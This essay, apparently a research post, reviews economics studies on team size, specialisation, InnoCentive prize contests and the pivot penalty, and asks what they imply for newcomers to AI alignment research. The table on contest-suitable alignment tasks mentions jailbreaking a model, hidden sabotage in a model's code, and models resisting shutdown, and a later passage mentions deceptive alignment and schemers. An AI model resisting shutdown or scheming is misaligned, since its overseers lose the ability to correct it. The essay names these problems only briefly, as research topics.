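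The three economists compared the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, such as integral equations and partial differential equations, with those where they had been weakest, such as commutative algebra. They used papers from 1970 to 2010 and dropped every paper with a Soviet author, so that new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians couldn't account for any rise in team size. In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 after it, or 33 per cent. In the Soviet-poor ones it rose from 1.26 to 1.55, or 23 per cent. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields therefore grew by about an extra 8 per cent (1.33 divided by 1.23), which matches the economists' regression. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that this is roughly a quarter of the growth in team size in those subfields.

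The timing fits, since the gap between the two groups was steady for two decades, started to widen after 1990 and became statistically clear about eight years later. Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited more Soviet work, and over any five years they published in about 7 per cent fewer areas than the comparison would predict. The extra narrowing was 6 per cent among researchers five years into their careers, but only 1 per cent when the same person was followed over time. So most of the specialising seems to have come from a change in who was publishing, with established mathematicians changing their own habits only slightly.

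The main estimate compares six subfields, and standard errors based on so few groups tend to be too small. When the economists compared the top three subfields with all the others, the extra rise in team size dropped to about 5 per cent. When they ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength instead of splitting them into two groups, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Soviet mathematicians arrived along with their papers, so competition for jobs might also explain the larger teams. The economists Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write outstanding papers. Mathematicians competing for scarce jobs might team up to spread their risks, regardless of any change in the frontier. To separate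 the two explanations, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japanese journals, since few Soviet mathematicians had moved to Japan, and found an extra rise in team size of about 7 per cent there. In the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis add that the effect appears outside the United States and doesn't track how many Soviet scholars had settled nearby. Competition may still have contributed, because the job market for mathematicians is international.

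Agrawal and colleagues also caution that people may respond differently to a sudden increase in knowledge than to the usual gradual one. When knowledge grows gradually, a mathematician can keep up by reading a little more each year and may not need a collaborator.

### Fast fields and slow fields

Bigger teams don't tell us who had the better ideas. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the same event to ask whether specialists or generalists gained from it. They took 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union who had each published at least four papers in the 1980s. Specialists had published in only one of the 33 subfields. The team identified generalists with the index

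1 − √(Σ s²)

where s is the share of a person's papers in each subfield. The index is 0 for someone with a single subfield and 0.29 for someone who divides their papers equally between two, and generalists were people above 0.29. So a "generalist" in this study could be a professional mathematician who worked in two branches of pure mathematics.

Teodoridis and colleagues classed the subfields where Soviet work had mattered most as fast areas, because new results were suddenly arriving there, and the rest as slow areas. They counted each paper once, plus once for every later citation, and compared how each group's output changed after 1989. The estimates below are scaled so that generalists in slow areas equal 100.

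| | Slow areas | Fast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

These figures adjust for each group's output before the collapse. Specialists fell 22 per cent behind generalists in slow areas and moved about 43 per cent ahead in fast ones. The team reports a larger gain for specialists, 83 per cent, because it compares their lead in fast areas with their deficit in slow ones. Most of that gain came from generalists doing badly in fast areas, since specialists there did only 16 per cent better than specialists elsewhere.

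The results were similar when the team looked only at hits, when it paired specialists with generalists who had equally strong records before 1989, and when it looked at mathematicians in Japan. Specialists and generalists showed no sign of diverging before the Soviet collapse.

Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists do better in fast-moving areas because they know where the gaps in their subfield are and can quickly see which new theorem fills one. When few new results arrive, specialists run out of ways to combine what they already know, and generalists do better because they can borrow from other subfields. Other mathematicians seem to have noticed this difference, since specialists in fast-moving areas attracted more collaborators while generalists there lost them. Part of the difference in output may therefore reflect who could find good collaborators, as well as who had better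 ideas.

This complicates the usual argument for outsiders. The Soviet results were new to the West, much as a method from biology might be new to alignment, and the people who already knew the receiving subfield best made most use of them. But these people were reading work close to their own expertise. A specialist in integral equations could follow a translated Soviet paper on the subject, whereas an alignment researcher may not recognise a useful idea in an ecology journal. The study also includes no real outsiders and doesn't cover people moving into a field that is new to them, which is where the pivot penalty applies.

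### Ways of making the burden lighter

Jones suggests two developments that could bring the frontier closer. One is a scientific revolution that simplifies what people need to know. Once astronomers had put the sun at the centre and given the planets elliptical orbits, students no longer had to master Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles upon circles for predicting planetary motion. Copernicus, however, had to know that system well to argue against it. Similarly, if Turner's complaint about reward is right and the field accepts it, future newcomers can skip a good deal of older writing, but Turner had to know that writing to say what was wrong with it.

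The other is better education, meaning anything that helps one generation pass its knowledge to the next faster. Jones thought human physiology probably limits how fast this can happen. He was writing long before language models could explain a theorem at three levels of difficulty or list the known objections to a proposal. Such models are now the obvious candidate for easing the burden of knowledge.

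In his model, that relief would let people learn more but not start work any earlier. Suppose that a language model makes everything in one field twice as quick to learn, which is equivalent to halving D. People would still spend the same fraction of their earnings on learning, but the same amount of learning would give them twice the breadth. With β at 0.5, their ideas would come 41 per cent faster, until the easier field drew in more people. Economists who wanted to know whether language models were helping would therefore do better to look for smaller teams and more movement between fields than for younger inventors, because the age at first invention could stay the same even if they were.

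Several things could cancel the gain. People who use language models to learn twice as fast may also use them to publish twice as much, which would double D again. Search is also only part of reaching the frontier. Nanda credits language models with making search easier, and this should reduce duplication in empirical work, where a finished experiment usually has a clear description. But an objection to a conceptual argument may be in a comment under an old forum post, in different vocabulary, and a newcomer who reads a fluent summary without it is unlikely to notice the omission. If many newcomers ask the same model the same questions, they may also work on the same topics.

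A language model won't help someone avoid the canon, either. A model trained on the Alignment Forum will probably explain the shutdown problem in the forum's terms, so its user picks up the framing in five minutes without the arguments behind it. That user could have the drawbacks of both reading the canon and skipping it, since they risk fixating on its framing and still can't tell whether an idea is old.

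A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure how much these tools help. An experimenter would collect 40 alignment proposals, half of them new and half already refuted, and have experts agree on which were old. Newcomers would then sort the proposals, some with a language model, some with only an ordinary search engine, and some after several weeks of reading. The number of old ideas each group recognised would measure distance from the frontier more directly than age at first patent does.

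### How much of this applies to alignment

Entrants to alignment often publish within months, as Nanda reports of the people he mentors. This doesn't show that the burden of knowledge is light, because Jones counts from birth, whereas Nanda counts from the first day of the programme. Someone who publishes on interpretability at 27 after four months in the field has also spent years on mathematics and programming, and those years are part of the time it takes to reach the frontier. To compare alignment with Jones's inventors, we would need to know the ages at which people first publish on alignment and whether those ages are rising.

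Alignment's own literature is a small part of the training a researcher needs to reach the frontier. Reading the whole alignment foundations cluster would take about a quarter of a working year, and the starting age of Jones's inventors rises by that much in less than four years. Jones's trend is therefore no reason to skip the reading. It is better evidence that general scientific training has become long, and someone who has already trained in another field has done most of the learning they need.

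Alignment as a whole is moving fast if pace is measured by growth in the number of papers. But the new results in the Soviet case mattered because they came with proofs, so mathematicians could build on them immediately. Empirical alignment research is fairly similar. When a team publishes a technique that works, others can use it the following week, and they will use it better if they know what people tried before. The mathematicians' experience suggests that newcomers to empirical alignment should specialise and keep up with recent papers.

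Conceptual alignment research probably moves more slowly. MAIA still teaches terms from 2019, though this may only mean that reading lists change slowly. Many forum posts also contain arguments that other researchers dispute, and nobody can build on them as they would on a theorem. If this part of the field is slow, the Soviet evidence favours people with a second area of knowledge. But the generalists who did well in slow areas had already published in the subfields they combined, so they had presumably read the literature of each. Their equivalent in alignment is a statistician or economist who knows the canon and still works in statistics or economics. Someone who has read nothing on alignment isn't like either group in the study.

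Newcomers could also follow the example of inventors in deep fields by reading one narrow part of the canon properly and relying on colleagues for the rest, an option that advice to newcomers tends to leave out. A person could read nearly everything on the shutdown problem in a few weeks and work with someone who knows interpretability. This should suit empirical projects, because people can divide the work. It suits conceptual work less well, because a person trying to restate the whole problem may need to hold most of it in their own head. In that case, β is high and narrow reading loses the most ideas.

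## The InnoCentive contests: outsiders who solved problems that firms could not

The generalists in the Soviet study were still mathematicians working on mathematics. InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly and opened in 2001, let researchers study people who worked on problems outside their own fields. Firms post scientific problems there, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve, and anyone can compete for the prize. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, call this approach broadcast search. A firm announces its problem widely and lets people decide whether they can help, instead of looking for the right expert.

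Their historical example is the prize the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board of judges, thought that only astronomy could provide a solution. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

### From 166 problems to 59 winners

The firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff began each contest by writing a statement of two to three pages that described the problem and gave the criteria for success, the deadline and the prize. Anyone could register. Solvers saw a summary first, and had to accept terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before opening the full statement. They didn't know who else was competing. InnoCentive screened the entries, and the firm's scientists then judged them without knowing who had sent them. The firm could pay one winner, several or none.

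For 58 per cent of the problems, solvers had to prove that their solution worked, for example by supplying the chemical or experimental data. The rest needed only a written proposal. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier working paper on the same contests, lists all the problems. One firm wanted an enzyme stabiliser for high pH, and another a way to make untrained rats urinate on demand. Prizes ran from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000.

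Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms posted 166 problems to a network that grew to about 80,000 people. Of those people, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted at least one solution. The firms declared 49 of the problems (29.5 per cent) solved and paid 59 people, about one in 17 of those who submitted solutions, for 75 winning entries.

These solutions took a lot of work. A problem drew about ten entries on average, and the entrants who later answered a survey had spent 43 hours each. If the other entrants worked as long, solvers spent about 1,400 hours for every problem solved, mostly on entries that lost. Firms didn't pay for those hours, but someone had to read about 22 entries for each winning one.

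### An effect on the edge of significance

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and received complete answers from 320 people, 39 of them winners. To measure expertise distance, they asked each person to place the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 at the boundary.

They then used two linked regressions. The first estimated which of the 12,786 people who had opened a problem would enter. The second estimated which of the 320 entrants would win, correcting for their choice to enter. It also controlled for sex, hours worked, familiarity with similar problems and range of scientific interests.

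People who were further from the problem were more likely to win. The coefficient on distance was 0.087, with a standard error of 0.045, which Jeppesen and Lakhani report as significant at the 5 per cent level. (If distance made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in 20.) They describe the effect as a 3.3 per cent rise in the odds of winning for each step on the scale, but that figure was significant only at the 10 per cent level, as was the coefficient when they left sex out of the regression. When they dropped the 36 people who had worked in teams, because they hadn't asked about team-mates' expertise, the coefficient fell to 0.080 and was no longer significant even at the 10 per cent level (p = 0.11).

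The published coefficients imply that the 3.3 per cent figure is a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of winning for someone who, according to the model, already has a 58 per cent chance. Only 12 per cent of the respondents won. For someone with a 12 per cent chance, one step would add roughly two percentage points.

Most of the people in the study weren't working far from their own field. The average distance rating was 2.9, which is inside the solver's own field. The published correlation between distance and winning implies that winners averaged about 3.3 and losers about 2.8. The typical winner was still working inside their own field, but a little nearer its edge than the typical loser.

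A second measure of distance compared solvers' scientific interests with each problem's discipline. Solvers ticked their interests on a list when they registered, and InnoCentive classified problems using the same list. People whose interests matched a problem's discipline were more likely to enter, but the match made no clear difference to who won. The first measure relied on people's own ratings, which they gave after the contest, so a winner may have remembered a problem as further from their field than it seemed at the time.

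Jeppesen and Lakhani also tested social distance, using women as a group that the scientific establishment tends to exclude. Women were less likely than men to enter, but those who did were 23.4 percentage points more likely to win, on the same basis as the 3.3. The result was significant at the 1 per cent level, though the survey included only seven women who had won. Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that the women who entered may simply have been better scientists than most of the men. The finding also has little to do with reading, since women trained in chemistry have presumably read as much chemistry as men with the same training.

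### What the winners brought with them

Popular accounts of the contests tend to leave out how much the entrants knew. Of the entrants surveyed, 65 per cent had a PhD and another 19 per cent had some other advanced degree, and on average they had finished their education 16 years earlier. Few can have been novices, so the contests provide almost no evidence about how novices perform.

Of the winners surveyed, 72.5 per cent had based their entry partly or wholly on an existing solution. In the working paper, Lakhani and colleagues report that 55 per cent of 40 winners used their own earlier solution and 60 per cent used someone else's. Most had to modify it heavily. Losers reported much the same mixture, so ignoring earlier solutions doesn't seem to have helped people win. The survey didn't ask whether the earlier solutions came from the problem's field or the solver's own, which is what a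 newcomer to alignment would most like to know.

Winners reported working an average of 112 hours, about three times as long as the losers' 33. The gap in the working paper is smaller, at 74 hours against 36, and a few people who worked hundreds of hours can shift such averages a lot. Long hours may partly result from having a good idea, since people with a hopeless one have reason to stop early.

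Specialists did slightly better than generalists. The more interests a person ticked at registration, the lower their chance of winning, although this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Lakhani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared problems instead of people. Firms were more likely to get a solution when the entrants had a wide range of interests between them but few interests each. Once the regression included these two measures, the number of entries made no clear difference. One firm wanted a food-grade polymer that could carry another substance, and it paid four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an expert on delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist. Each used a method familiar from their own work.

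Both papers also describe an abnormality that a firm had seen during drug research and that toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not explain. A protein crystallographer explained it within weeks, using methods common in her field. She was an outsider to toxicology, but the problem she solved may have been about crystals. The list of problems has only three under toxicology, and one of them concerns "paracrystalline arrays", which are crystal-like structures, in the mitochondria of cells.

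### Problems that had already defeated the insiders

The biggest difficulty in applying these results elsewhere is a selection effect. Firms mostly posted problems that their own scientists had failed to solve, sometimes after several years of trying. The field's standard methods had usually been tried already, and the problems they solved were mostly never posted on InnoCentive.

Suppose a firm meets 100 problems. Methods from its own field would solve 70 of them. Methods from other fields would solve 14 of those 70 and six of the other 30, or 20 in all. The firm's scientists solve their 70 and post the remaining 30. Outsiders then solve six, while insiders who try the standard methods again solve none. Someone who looked only at the contest would see six wins for outsiders and none for insiders, although the insiders' methods are three and a half times as likely to work on a new problem.

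Real contests are less extreme, because chemists elsewhere know things that one firm's chemists don't, but the process will still favour distant solvers to some degree. For alignment, this means outsiders are more likely to help with old problems where specialists are stuck than with new ones. Researchers have been looking for a utility function that solves the shutdown problem since at least 2015, so a fresh method might be very useful there. If someone noticed a strange behaviour in a language model last month, researchers haven't yet had time to find out whether the standard methods work on it.

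Solvers also selected themselves, and Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that people very far from a problem probably stayed away. If those people had entered, the benefit of distance might have levelled off or become a disadvantage. We therefore can't infer from the contests how well a randomly chosen outsider would do.

The judges may also have been biased. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that a firm's scientists, after years of failure, might prefer entries that look different from anything they have tried. That preference is reasonable, but it would make a solver's distance from the problem's field look more useful than it is.

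### Later tests of expertise distance

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, used the same seven-point question in another survey of InnoCentive entrants. They wrote to 3,005 people who had entered contests between December 2009 and May 2012. They analysed the answers of 230 whose contests had produced a winner, and the main regression included the 218 of these with sufficiently complete data.

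This time distance by itself had no detectable relationship with winning. The odds ratio was 0.99, where 1 would mean no relationship, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.29. That interval includes an effect of the size Jeppesen and Lakhani found, so the second study neither refutes nor supports the first. People who worked more hours were again more likely to win, and those hours included reading and discussion as well as thinking.

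Acar and van den Ende also asked how many fields each person had drawn on. Distant solvers had the best odds when they worked long hours and drew on few fields, while solvers close to the problem did best when they worked long hours and drew on many. Distance hardly mattered among people who put in little work. The researchers had predicted this combined effect of distance, hours and number of fields, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.008). But it comes from splitting 218 people by all three variables, so it needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

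Their explanation supports reading, at least for outsiders. They think a person from another field has to concentrate on learning the new one before they can see where their own knowledge fits. An insider already knows the field and gains more by looking outside it. If they are right, a statistician new to alignment would benefit from studying one problem closely, and an alignment researcher from reading some statistics.

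Distance alone had no effect in this study, but the title of the Association for Psychological Science's press summary, *The Creative Power of ‘Outsiders’*, does not reflect this.

Acar and van den Ende also interviewed the InnoCentive staff who dealt with the firms. One said that to win "you do not just need a solution but the most novel solution". This supports the suspicion that judges favoured unfamiliar approaches, though a firm with a long-standing problem may have had good reason to prefer them.

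An experimenter can remove much of the selection effect by giving everyone the same problems. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, did this with 71 roofers, 71 carpenters and 71 inline skaters. All three groups use safety gear so uncomfortable that people avoid wearing it. Interviewers telephoned the participants and asked each for ideas to improve roofers' safety belts, carpenters' masks and skaters' kneepads, with up to five minutes per product. Each participant was an insider on one problem and an outsider on two, so differences in talent between insiders and outsiders couldn't explain the results. Eight experts rated the 639 ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from.

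Outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel than insiders' and 0.22 less useful. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an outsider's idea would be rated more novel than an insider's about 55 times in 100 and more useful about 44 times in 100. Both differences grew with the distance between the outsider's field and the problem's. Roofers and carpenters, both craftsmen, differed less from insiders when they worked on each other's gear than when they worked on kneepads. The gain in novelty was larger among the most novel ideas, reaching 0.41 standard deviations at the 85th percentile. This matters because a firm develops only a few ideas out of hundreds, although the most novel ideas may not be the most useful.

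This experiment comes closer than the contests to testing what happens when people don't know a field's existing solutions. Franke and colleagues excluded people who had experience in more than one of the three groups, so the outsiders knew little about the gear beyond a few sentences describing it. But they knew their own gear, and the results can't separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of not being fixated on existing solutions. Research also takes much longer than the five minutes participants spent on the telephone. An alignment researcher can spend a month finding out why a novel idea won't work, so usefulness would matter more in research than it did in this experiment.

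*Inspiration Source Distance and Design Ideation* (2014) instead measured how far people's sources of inspiration were from the problem. It analysed a platform for design ideas and found that conceptually closer sources were more beneficial than distant ones, across different design problems. This doesn't contradict the results on safety gear, since an outsider can use sources close to the problem, but it is a reason to doubt that distance helps in general.

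The evidence that distance helps is weak for winning contests and stronger for producing novel ideas. None of these studies measured how much of the problem field's literature the solvers had read.

### Which alignment problems would suit a contest

InnoCentive's solvers could skip some reading and start from a two- or three-page problem statement, partly because the insiders who wrote it had already done that reading. Somebody had to decide which part of a research project to separate from the rest and what would count as success. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clear problem statement and clear criteria for success as essential to this approach. They also suggest that some of the 117 unsolved problems may have failed because the firms hadn't separated them properly, so a solution depended on things the statement left out.

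An alignment problem resembles the problems in these contests if someone can state it briefly, judges can check a solution, and a solution is useful without progress on everything else. The examples below are a rough attempt to apply these tests.

| Task | Can someone state it in three pages? | Can judges check a solution? | Is it separable from the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a particular model break a particular rule | Yes | Yes, by running the attack | Yes |
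| Prove or refute a stated conjecture about idealised agents | Yes | Yes, by checking the proof | Yes, though its importance may not be |
| Detect sabotage that testers have hidden in a model's code | Yes | Yes, on hidden examples | Partly, because later models may use other methods |
| Stop a model resisting shutdown without making it less capable | Mostly | Only in the situations tested | Partly |
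| Decide how likely training is to produce deceptive alignment | No | No agreed test exists | No |

Most of the suitable tasks are in empirical alignment research. A security engineer who has never heard of mesa-optimisers could find an attack that makes a model break a rule, without knowing why anyone cared about the rule, and the model's developers could confirm it the same day. Outsiders could contribute here having read very little of the canon, provided that insiders had chosen the task well.

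Some conceptual problems would also fit, once somebody has turned them into mathematics. For the question in "Corrigibility", for example, an insider could list the properties that a utility function must have, and a mathematician from another field could look for such a function or prove that none exists. Checking the proof might take a few days. But if the list was wrong, a perfect proof would do little for safety, and a mathematician who had read only the problem statement would have no particular reason to question the list.

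The question about deceptive alignment would be hard to turn into a contest because researchers disagree about what to count when they argue that schemers are likely, as the exchange between Turner and Hubinger showed. A firm's chemists could at least agree on whether they had the compound they wanted. There have been prize contests in alignment on questions less settled than the chemists', and their judges had to rely much more on opinion.

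A firm that writes a problem statement also passes on its own framing of the problem. Firms could accept this because they wanted an answer to their own question, but some people hope outsiders will tell alignment researchers that they are asking the wrong question. Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders might help to define problems as well as solve them, since some winners seem to have understood a problem differently from the firm that posted it. They can't test this with their data, because insiders had written the problem statement before each contest began.

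## Researchers who change fields: the pivot penalty and the deaths of star scientists

InnoCentive's solvers could send in one answer and go back to their own work, but a researcher who moves into alignment usually has to choose problems there, publish on them and persuade people in the field to use the results. Two large studies seem to give conflicting results on how well researchers do in new areas. In one, people's work did worse the further they moved from their earlier work. In the other, outsiders wrote a wave of highly cited papers in subfields whose leading scientist had died.

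### Measuring a change of direction

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departs from its author's recent work. (Benjamin Jones, who studied the American inventors, is one of the team.) They compared the journals that an author cites in a new paper with the journals the same author cited over the previous three years. If u lists the earlier number of references to each journal and v lists the new ones, then

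pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when the lists have no journal in common. Take an ecologist who writes a paper on an epidemic:

| Journal | References in earlier papers | References in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| An ecology journal | 6 | 0 |
| A statistics journal | 8 | 3 |
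| An epidemiology journal | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the products gives 24. The lengths of the two lists are √(6² + 8²) = 10 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/50 = 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If a paper has several authors, its pivot is the average of theirs.

A paper that stays within its author's broad field typically has a pivot of about 0.5, and a paper that moves to another field typically has one of about 0.7. Hill and colleagues give three examples from 2020. A researcher who had modelled the concentration of crime in cities had a pivot of 0.95 when he or she published on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. Someone who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a coronavirus vaccine had a pivot of 0.51. A virologist who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels had a pivot of 0.18.

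This measure is based on references, so it is closer to what people read than age at first patent or distance from a contest problem. But it doesn't separate readers of a field's literature from non-readers, which is the comparison that would help settle the dispute about the alignment canon. An economist new to alignment who writes about the shutdown problem would have a large pivot if she worked through the alignment literature and cited it, but a pivot near 0 if she cited only her usual economics journals. Researchers with large pivots have therefore mostly looked up at least some unfamiliar literature, so their results can't show what happens to those who skip it. The study also leaves out novices, since it covers only researchers with at least five papers.

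### Fewer hits, including at the very top

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into 20 equal groups by size of pivot. Hits, defined here as the top 5 per cent of papers, made up 7.4 per cent of the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent of the group with the largest. Average citations also fell, from about 30 per cent above the norm for the field and year in the first group to about 55 per cent below it in the last. Those groups are the extremes, and for an ordinary switch to another broad field, the team estimates that the chance of a hit falls by about two percentage points, or roughly 40 per cent.

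Small-pivot papers were about three times as likely as large-pivot ones to reach the top 10 per cent by citations, and about seven times as likely to reach the top 0.1 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders make up for a lower average by producing more of the rare papers that change a field.

Papers that nobody publishes don't appear in these comparisons, so the team also followed 1.07 million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or similar outlet within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. If the same proportion applied to the main sample, about 1.5 per cent of all large-pivot manuscripts would become hits, instead of 2.2 per cent. (The supplement to the paper gives the reduction as two-thirds, but the formula printed beside it gives one-third.)

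Patents allow a partial check on whether these figures merely reflect a field's bias against unfamiliar framings. Among 1.72 million American patents, inventors who moved further also had fewer hits, and their patents were worth less, judging by how the owner's share price moved on the day of the grant. Share prices don't depend on the opinions of a field's researchers, but companies often assign inventors to topics, so the results include moves that inventors didn't choose and may not have had a good idea for.

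### Comparing a person with themselves

Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change direction, in which case their papers would get fewer citations even if moving did no harm. To deal with this selection effect, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Each figure below is the fall, in percentage points, in the chance of a hit between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1, for papers published in 2010.

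| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Across all authors | 7.8 points |
| By the same author | 5.3 points |
| By the same author, 1 to 3 years into a career | 5.0 points |
| By the same author, 4 to 9 years in | 3.7 points |
| By the same author, 10 or more years in | 3.1 points |

Comparing papers by the same person removes about a third of the gap. The remaining gap is still large, with the chance of a hit falling from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. Both figures are higher than in the main sample because prolific authors, who have more hits, count once for every paper. The rows for career stage cover only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, and the differences between those rows could easily be due to chance. Still, they suggest that youth doesn't protect researchers from the penalty.

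Even within one person's work, a researcher might turn to a distant topic when they have run out of good ideas in their usual area. The team therefore looked for events that push researchers to change topics. They found 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its journal retracted it, and matched them with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected group's pivots grew by 0.037 more than the comparison group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

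This supports the claim that moving causes the decline, but it doesn't show how big the effect is. At the rate in the table, a shift of 0.037 would account for a drop of only about 0.2 points. Researchers whose subject has just lost an important result may do worse for other reasons, for example because others stop citing that whole line of work. Forced moves may also do more harm than chosen ones. People usually come to alignment by choice, so their situation is different from that of researchers who had to move.

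COVID-19 is a closer parallel to alignment, because it attracted researchers to a problem they thought urgent. Authors in 2020 who had moved further from their earlier work published in journals with fewer hits, even after adjustments for their earlier impact, career age, team size and funding. The papers were too recent to judge by their own citations. But larger pivots were associated with weaker journals in only about 60 per cent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90 per cent for other papers that year.

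### Reputation or missing expertise

The penalty could arise because readers overlook or distrust papers by people they haven't heard of. It could also arise because newcomers lack the expertise to choose good problems and avoid known mistakes. More reading could help only in the second case, and even then some of the missing expertise may be practical skill that people don't get from texts.

Hill and colleagues tested the first explanation with authors who had published several papers in the same journal, since those papers carry the same name and reach roughly the same subscribers. For these authors, the chance of a hit fell by 4.1 percentage points in an ordinary within-person comparison and by 3.1 points when both papers were in the same journal, so about three-quarters of the penalty remained.

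The missing quarter may not all be due to reputation. Editors reject weak papers, so two papers in the same journal are also more alike in quality than two picked at random. The remaining three-quarters may not all be due to lack of expertise either. A general science journal has readers in many fields, so a chemist who is well known to its chemistry readers can be unknown to its ecology readers.

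*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who were changing discipline faced a penalty, even though people at that stage have hardly any reputation to lose. A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the penalty. This could mean that committees trust people they know, or that applicants with such letters have already learned some of the new subject.

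*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to have exceptional publication records. Departments may have supported them less well, but the result is hard to explain by prejudice in admissions alone. If committees had been turning away good applicants merely for coming from another discipline, those they admitted should have been better than average.

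Colleagues could in principle supply the missing expertise. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did have more impact, but within each kind of team, larger pivots were still associated with less impact. For an outsider considering alignment, this suggests that working with someone in the field is worthwhile but doesn't fully offset the pivot penalty.

Highly cited papers tend to rest mostly on familiar combinations of sources, and large-pivot papers tend not to, so the team also considered whether this difference explains the penalty. But among papers with almost identical conventionality scores, those with a pivot of 1 were still about ten percentage points less likely to be hits than those with a pivot of 0. Citing a field's usual combinations of sources doesn't seem to be enough to escape the penalty. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to become an insider by working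 through a reading list, although a list of references is poor evidence of how well someone understood them.

Research on specialisation also suggests an advantage to staying near one's existing field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* made comparisons within individual careers and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with about 25 per cent more citations per paper. The advantage shrank with experience but didn't become a disadvantage.

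Machine learning, the field nearest to empirical alignment research, provides some evidence in favor of changing direction. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. After 2013, those who kept to their earlier directions published more papers but had less impact, and the loss grew gradually over the decade. The researchers who adapted were already in machine learning, so they aren't comparable to an ecologist arriving from outside. But the study shows that researchers can lose impact by keeping to their old direction when the whole field changes. Someone deciding whether to leave an old topic should therefore compare the new topic with the old one's likely future, which may be worse than its past.

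### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified the 452 who died while still active between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61.

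Deaths are useful for this purpose because leaders may retire or change topic when a subject is exhausted, whereas a sudden death has little to do with the state of the subject. Of the 452 scientists, 185 died suddenly, and the main results held when the economists analysed sudden and expected deaths separately.

They defined a subfield around each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They found the other articles in each subfield with a tool in PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, that matches keywords, titles and abstracts without using citations or co-authorship. The yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz had 12 such papers when he died in 2003, and the tool found 72 articles related to one of them, on how yeast forms spores. The subfields are therefore much smaller than most people would call a field, and a star usually had several.

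For comparison, the economists took papers by living stars of similar age that had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They built subfields around these papers in the same way, giving them 31,142 subfields that hadn't lost a star to compare with the 3,076 that had. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, and the economists compared how each changed afterwards.

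The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Five years after the death, the rise had fully made up for the fall. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The increase in papers by non-collaborators was larger further up the citation ranking, ranging from none among poorly cited papers to a large one among the most cited. Most of the people responsible had published little or nothing in the subfield before. But Azoulay and colleagues note that these newcomers weren't necessarily novices, and only 1.24 per cent of articles in these subfields came from people with no earlier publications at all.

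These newcomers worked on the subfields' central topics, using more recent science than was usual there. The growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield, and mostly from papers that didn't cite the star. This doesn't show that outsiders succeed by not reading the canon, because people read much that they don't cite, and even before a star's death an average article took only about 5 per cent of its references from its own subfield. An article with 30 references would cite one or two such papers, so citing none is a small departure from normal. The newcomers also didn't overturn the subfield's earlier work, since later researchers who cited them often went on citing it too.

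In the working paper, the three economists concluded that star scientists tend to keep their position "a bit too long". But in the published version, they called the effect on society ambiguous. One reason is that the newcomers didn't publish more in total. They wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere, so the subfield gained partly at the expense of others.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

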